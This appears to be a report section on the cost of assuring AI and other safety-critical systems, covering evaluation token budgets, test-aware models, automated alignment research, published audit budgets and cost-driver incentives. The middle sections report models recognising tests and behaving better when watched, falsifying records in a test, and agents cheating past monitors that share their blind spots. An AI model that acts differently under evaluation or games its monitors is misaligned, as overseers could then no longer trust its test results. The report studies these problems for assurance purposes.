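The effort of running a given suite changes much less. METR runs each task six times and has people check any runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

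### Larger run budgets

A longer task also takes an agent more steps. Testers cap the number of tokens an agent may use, and an agent that reaches the cap fails the task even if it was about to succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much these caps matter.

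Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 398 tasks from five benchmarks, with much larger budgets than usual. Each model attempted every task ten times, for a total of 23,880 runs. In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether its answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
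| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a patient asking a medical question gets no such feedback.

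McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests: a set of 71 short challenges, capped at 50 million tokens, and a simulated attack called The Last Ones, capped at 100 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

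AISI also calculated an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks. For one recent model, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The model had the same parameters in both cases, so an assessor who counted only parameters would have missed this sixfold increase.

Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while most of the later ones kept improving at higher budgets. An assessor who wants to claim that a model can't do something therefore has to keep raising the budget until the model's score levels off, which may take longer for a more capable model.

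How fast the budget must grow is less certain. AISI reports that the tokens needed rise with human task time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task 40 times as long needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens. But in the same article AISI also reports that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions, which implies a much steeper rise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that among tasks agents complete, the cost of an agent relative to a human doesn't rise with task length. That fits the slower rise, although agents may complete only the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

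Capability can also make testing cheaper. On four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A hospital that only wants summaries of its notes might therefore pay less to test a more capable model. But an assessor who has to find the limits of what a model can do pays more as capability increases.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better in tests than in use. In September 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model had become more likely to recognise tests during its training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities.

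Size can't explain the rise. OpenAI doesn't publish o3's size, but reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters without adding any. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain it either, because related reasoning about graders and oversight grew even where the overall length of reasoning stayed about the same. The cause might still be the training method rather than capability in general, because the method rewards a model for working out what a grader will score highly.

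Results from open models, whose sizes are public, are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and concluded that recognition of tests rises predictably with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside 11 models. In two of its three families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the strongest signal didn't rise steadily with size and sometimes fell. The earlier study had left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, so the trend it found may partly reflect the choice of models.

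Tests provide less evidence when a model can recognise them. Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and an assessor needs 3,000 failure-free trials that the model doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the assessor needs to run about 3,800 trials. If it recognises 90%, the assessor needs 30,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough.

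A model may recognise that it is being tested more often than it says so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that frontier models do much better than chance when asked directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Training can also make this recognition harder to detect. In one o3 test about falsifying records, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had better motives or had stopped writing down its reasoning about being graded.

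It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it changed open models' answers little, if at all.

Assessors have to check whether a model can tell their simulated scenarios from real work, whatever the answer turns out to be. To check this for its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute collected records of its own staff using Anthropic's coding agent. Nobody needs to do this extra work for a network that reads postcodes.

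### Automating the work

More capable models can also do some of the assurance work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) describes an experiment on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The experiment was mostly about fixing models rather than assuring them, but the AI agents also had to test every fix.

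Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, and a monitor checked its code. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about one benchmark the researchers held back.

The best methods improved results on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is some evidence that greater size alone doesn't make a new fix necessary. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the safety of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.

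Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the humans tried. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, which the humans could not do, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The fixes also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experiment's check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure, and the agents needed a benchmark to work on a failure.

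An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Using an agent therefore lowers the unit rate in the cost formula but leaves the quantity unchanged. Reviewing 1,000 logs at 15 minutes each would cost $37,500 with a researcher and $1,000 with an agent working at the same speed.

The assessor then needs evidence that the agent catches failures reliably. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, someone has to give it 300 known failures and see it catch them all. A new version of the agent, or a new kind of failure, would probably need another 300. The cost of this testing doesn't grow with the number of logs, so it is worth paying if there are enough of them.

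Chen and colleagues' monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but that count excludes any cheating the monitors missed. The monitors ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may share the agents' blind spots. Human-designed checks can fail as well. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not revealed the severe misalignment it later found while investigating its models' cybersecurity incidents.

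### Data that would settle the dispute

Developers could settle much of this question by publishing the staff hours and computing time they spend assuring each release, along with the model's size, capability and deployment scope. A company that wanted to keep its parameter counts secret could publish only the ratio of each model's count to the previous model's.

These invented figures show what to look for. All four models have the same scope.

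| Model | Parameters | Time horizon | Assurance effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
| B | 100 billion | 8 hours | 2,500 hours |
| C | 400 billion | 1 hour | 1,100 hours |
| D | 400 billion | 8 hours | 2,600 hours |

Here, making the horizon eight times longer adds 1,500 hours, while quadrupling the parameters adds only 100. But someone who saw only A and D would know that the larger, more capable model took 2.6 times the work and couldn't tell whether size or capability was responsible. Successive flagship models mostly differ in both size and capability, as A and D do.

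Some real pairs of models are more like A and B. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3 to reason at length, so R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters. METR has evaluated both. If it published the hours and tokens each evaluation took, readers could compare them, and any difference couldn't be due to size.

Assurance effort also depends on company policy and the law. A compute threshold can add duties for a developer even when the model needs no extra tests, so the published hours would have to be split into testing and paperwork.

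## Total assurance cost under each driver

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). If assuring each parameter cost as much as a line of certified aircraft software, which Synopsys puts at $25 to $100, assuring the model would cost about $26 trillion to $105 trillion. The higher figure is close to the world's annual economic output.

At the same rates, assuring one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has 13,000 parameters, would cost $325,000 to $1.3 million. That is believable for a small network, but a plausible total for one system is poor evidence that parameters are the right unit for estimating cost.

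The absurd total shows that the rate for code can't be applied to parameters, because nobody writes, reviews and tests parameters one by one.

Assurance cost could still depend on size, because the rate per parameter could be far lower. At $1 per million parameters, assuring Mistral Large 4 would cost about $1 million and assuring the ACAS Xu network would cost 1.3 cents. A flat rate can therefore fit both systems only if a fixed cost makes up nearly all of the smaller one's total. Cost could also rise much less than proportionally with size.

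It's also unclear which parameters to count. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only part of the network, 52 billion parameters, is active for each token. Counting those alone would cut the lower total from $26 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Its predecessor, which Mistral (2025) released eleven months earlier, had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, so the total parameter count rose by 56% and the active count by 27%.

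### Three systems in the cost model

The table shows what each driver would count for an ACAS Xu network, a driverless taxi service and Mistral Large 4.

| Driver | Collision-avoidance network | Driverless taxi service | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13,000 (known) | Known to the maker | 1.05 trillion, 52 billion active (known) |
| Inputs and tasks | Five inputs (known) | One task, with traffic situations that testers sample (estimated) | Complete task list unavailable |
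| Hazards and failure rates | Near misses (known), with a tolerated rate for each aircraft type (estimated) | Deaths, injuries and crashes, with human rates for comparison (known) | Threats that each company lists (known), most tolerated rates unavailable |
| Operating conditions | Ranges of the five inputs (known) | Combinations of weather, roads and so on (estimated) | Different for each customer, full list unavailable |
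| Training data | The lookup table that the networks replace (known) | Amount known to the maker, coverage estimated | Amount known to the maker, coverage unavailable |

The language model has an exact parameter count but no complete list of tasks or conditions. An estimator who wants a precise number will be tempted to use the parameter count only because it is exact.

The next table converts some of these quantities into dollars. The totals are illustrative, exclude fixed costs and use a rigour multiplier of 1. Drivers and graders cost $50 an hour, specialists $100 and computers $3. A simulated encounter takes a tenth of a second, and each driving test run takes five minutes. Each query to the language model has 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, at Mistral's prices of $0.70 and $2.10 per million tokens, respectively.

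| System | What the estimator counts | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5,000 lines of code to run the network, at $25 to $100 | $125,000–$500,000 |
| Collision avoidance | 186 proofs, at most 116 seconds each | Under $20 |
| Collision avoidance | 3 million simulated encounters | $250 |
| Taxi | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver | $100,000 |
| Taxi | 28 sets of conditions, 3,000 runs each | $350,000 |
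| Taxi | 275 million miles, to match the human death rate | $550 million |
| Language model | 600,000 benchmark queries | $670 |
| Language model | 3 million queries, with people grading the answers | $2.5 million |
| Language model | Four EU risks, 20 days each for three specialists | $192,000 |

For the small network, the ordinary code costs far more than the computing for the proofs. Engineers must still choose which properties to prove and argue that those properties capture safe behaviour, which would cost $40,000 if ten properties took 40 hours each.

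The taxi has the widest range because its total depends on what the testing has to show. In California, makers of light autonomous vehicles must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Showing that the cars match the human death rate would take 275 million miles, 5,500 times the distance required with a safety driver.

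Running 3 million queries on the language model, Mistral Large 4, costs only $3,360, and grading accounts for nearly all the rest of the assurance cost. Mistral Large 4 has six times as many parameters as OpenAI's davinci, but running the HELM queries on it would cost less than a tenth as much, if the assumed query length is about right.

### Published budgets and estimates

Few published figures cover the assurance of a whole AI system, but they are enough to test the orders of magnitude.

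The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate. It covers the extra work that a draft of the EU's AI Act would have required for one general-purpose model.

| Training compute (operations) | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | about €820,000 |
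| 10^26 | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | about €1.4 million |

Assuring a model with a hundred times the compute therefore costs 1.7 times as much, or about 8% more for each doubling. This increase rests on The Future Society's assumptions, not on measurements. It assumed that internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, that the chance of failing the first external evaluation rises from 10% to 90%, and that the most advanced models need a longer external evaluation. Because it used compute as a stand-in for general capability, we can't use its figures to separate the effect of size from that of capability.

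If Mistral trained Large 4 on 32 trillion tokens, training took about 10^25 operations, by the usual rule of thumb applied to the active parameters. The same method gives a total assurance cost of about €980,000, or a little under one euro per million parameters. The cost per parameter is roughly 25 million times lower than the bottom of the range for code.

The Future Society's estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out work that developers already do. The group calls its calculations "back-of-the-envelope", and it had a reason to want a low figure because it was arguing for stricter rules. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be around $100 million.

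According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for one high-risk AI system costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. These figures are close to the illustrative costs for the collision-avoidance network and the four EU risks, although compliance and assurance only partly overlap.

Based on staffing figures, narrower assurance jobs appear to cost less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot in which two outside auditors would work full-time at an AI company for about three months. They would hold about two audits a week, and meetings would take 132 hours of the company's staff time. If everyone's time costs $100 an hour, the pilot would cost about $117,000, or $5,300 for each of 22 audits.

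The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was smaller still. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. That is 144 hours, or $14,400 at the same rate. The investigators could address only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. The low cost reflects these limits and is a poor measure of how much work the incident deserved.

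An auditor's access to a model can change the cost of an audit even when the model's parameters, behaviours and deployment scope stay the same. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks as auditors and varied their size, number of queries and access to the model. More queries and larger auditors helped more than internal access in measuring how differently a classifier treated two groups, but detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response depended on internal access. An assessor without it might pay for many more queries and still be unable to detect the swap.

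Computing costs are easier to predict. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits claims of self-improvement in models, describes a test of 1,163 problems with 128 attempts each at four checkpoints, or about 600,000 answers. Its three main audits cost $1,465 in total. It says testers can estimate such a budget beforehand from the number of problems, attempts and checkpoints, and the length of the answers. This supports estimating cost from the number of tasks and repeats, at least for computing.

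Checking the test questions is also cheap. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent checked tasks from six benchmarks at average costs of $0.40 to $0.80 per task. Costs varied only twofold, although the benchmarks ranged from expert questions to operating a computer. At those rates, checking a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400. But the UK's AI Security Institute said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

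The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, which gives a rough upper limit on what it spends testing one model. The actual figure must be much lower, because the budget also pays for research and grants and the institute tests many models. At $1.30 to the pound, the $26 trillion estimate for Mistral Large 4 is about 300,000 times the institute's annual budget.

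For driverless vehicles, California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) estimated that reporting data under the new rules would cost $5.8 million in the first year and $6.8 million in each later year. The notice doesn't make clear whether this is for each manufacturer or for all of them. If the 31 companies then testing with drivers shared it equally, each would pay about $219,000 a year after the first year. Neither the total nor the per-company figure includes test driving or the safety case, so they can't confirm the taxi totals above.

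### How each change affects the total

The table below shows how yearly cost would multiply if one driver alone determined it. The baseline is a system with ten tasks, ten hazards, ten operating factors with four levels each and one release a year. The conditions column is based on the number of tests needed to cover every pair of levels, and the data column on the number of test samples across the full grid. All the multipliers are illustrative.

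| Change | Parameters | Tasks | Hazards and rates | Conditions | Data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the parameters | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Price per run stays the same |
| Double the tasks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No new hazards, new test data for each task |
| Add a city with the same conditions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Location isn't an operating factor |
| Add a weather condition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.25 | It becomes a fifth level of weather |
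| Add a hazard | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | Separate tests, same rate for each hazard |
| Make the tolerated failure rate ten times stricter | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | Every trial succeeds |
| Release twice as often | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Testers repeat everything except data collection |

The first row leaves out the effect of parameter count on the price of each run. If doubling the parameters doubled that price, the language-model example with 3 million queries would cost another $3,360 on top of $2.5 million, an increase of about 0.1%. With automatic grading, the same change could nearly double the total cost.

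A new hazard adds almost nothing to the total cost if the existing trials can also test for it. If the analyst instead divides one overall allowance equally among the hazards, going from 10 hazards to 11 multiplies the total cost by 1.21 (11² ÷ 10²).

If the developer repeats all 28 tests in snow, the new weather condition has a multiplier of 2 in the conditions column. The tenfold stricter failure rate doesn't change the number of sets of conditions, but each set would need ten times as many runs. A real budget would combine several columns in this way.

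Deploying in a new city probably requires some additional assurance work, as Waymo's preparations in Denver show. Under California's proposal for heavy trucks, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 test miles needed at each stage could come from other jurisdictions. A company that had already driven 500,000 miles in Texas would need another 100,000 in California, a multiplier of 1.2 on test miles. The reuse fraction of 0.8 comes from a proposed rule, though, and California DMV gives no evidence in the notice that Texan miles predict Californian failures that well.

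Reuse also changes the last row. If an update needs only a fifth of the original work, two releases in the first year cost 1.2 times as much as one.

### What each count would reward

A supplier that pays for assurance by the parameter has a reason to build smaller networks. This reduces risk if the smaller network can do less harm, as when a company replaces a general-purpose model with a postcode reader. But a small model can still be dangerously capable, and it may make more mistakes at its ordinary job. If only active parameters counted, a supplier could add any number of inactive experts without paying more for assurance.

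If assurance cost depends on the number of tasks, the cheapest way to reduce it is to shorten the list. Deleting a task from the tests lowers the count but not the risk, because the model is still just as able to do the task. Removing the task from the product lowers both. For example, an online shop that takes away its agent's power to pay refunds no longer needs to test for wrong refunds, and a hostile email can't trigger one.

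A supplier can also reduce testing by changing its hazard list. Merging several hazards into one reduces the number of tests without making anyone safer. Designing a hazard out of the system, for example by having a pilot catch the network's misses, can justify a less strict target for the network. If the supplier instead raises the tolerated rate of harm tenfold without such a safeguard, it needs a tenth as many trials but accepts ten times as much harm.

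A narrower operational design domain (ODD) reduces risk as long as the system stays inside it. If data drives the cost, the supplier could also shrink the grid by using wider bins, but this would not change the system's exposure to rare conditions.

Regulators can make the boundary harder to manipulate. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists changes for which a manufacturer must modify its driverless testing permit, such as a new area, a new type of road, different hours or a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one. Because the comparison is with the approved speed, a company can't avoid the rule through several small increases. Changes to the operational design domain (ODD) get a substantive review, while adding vehicles needs only a basic update. This difference is consistent with the ODD driving assurance cost, though it ignores the extra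 accidents a larger fleet would have.

Charging for each release would encourage suppliers to release less often. Cancelling a risky update avoids any new faults it would have introduced. But a supplier that combines ten updates into one release pays for nine fewer releases while making all the same changes, and the cause of a failure becomes harder to find. Combining updates also delays repairs. If a robotaxi company found that its cars drove into floodwater, it could save money on assurance by leaving the fix until the next scheduled release, but the cars would remain unsafe until then.
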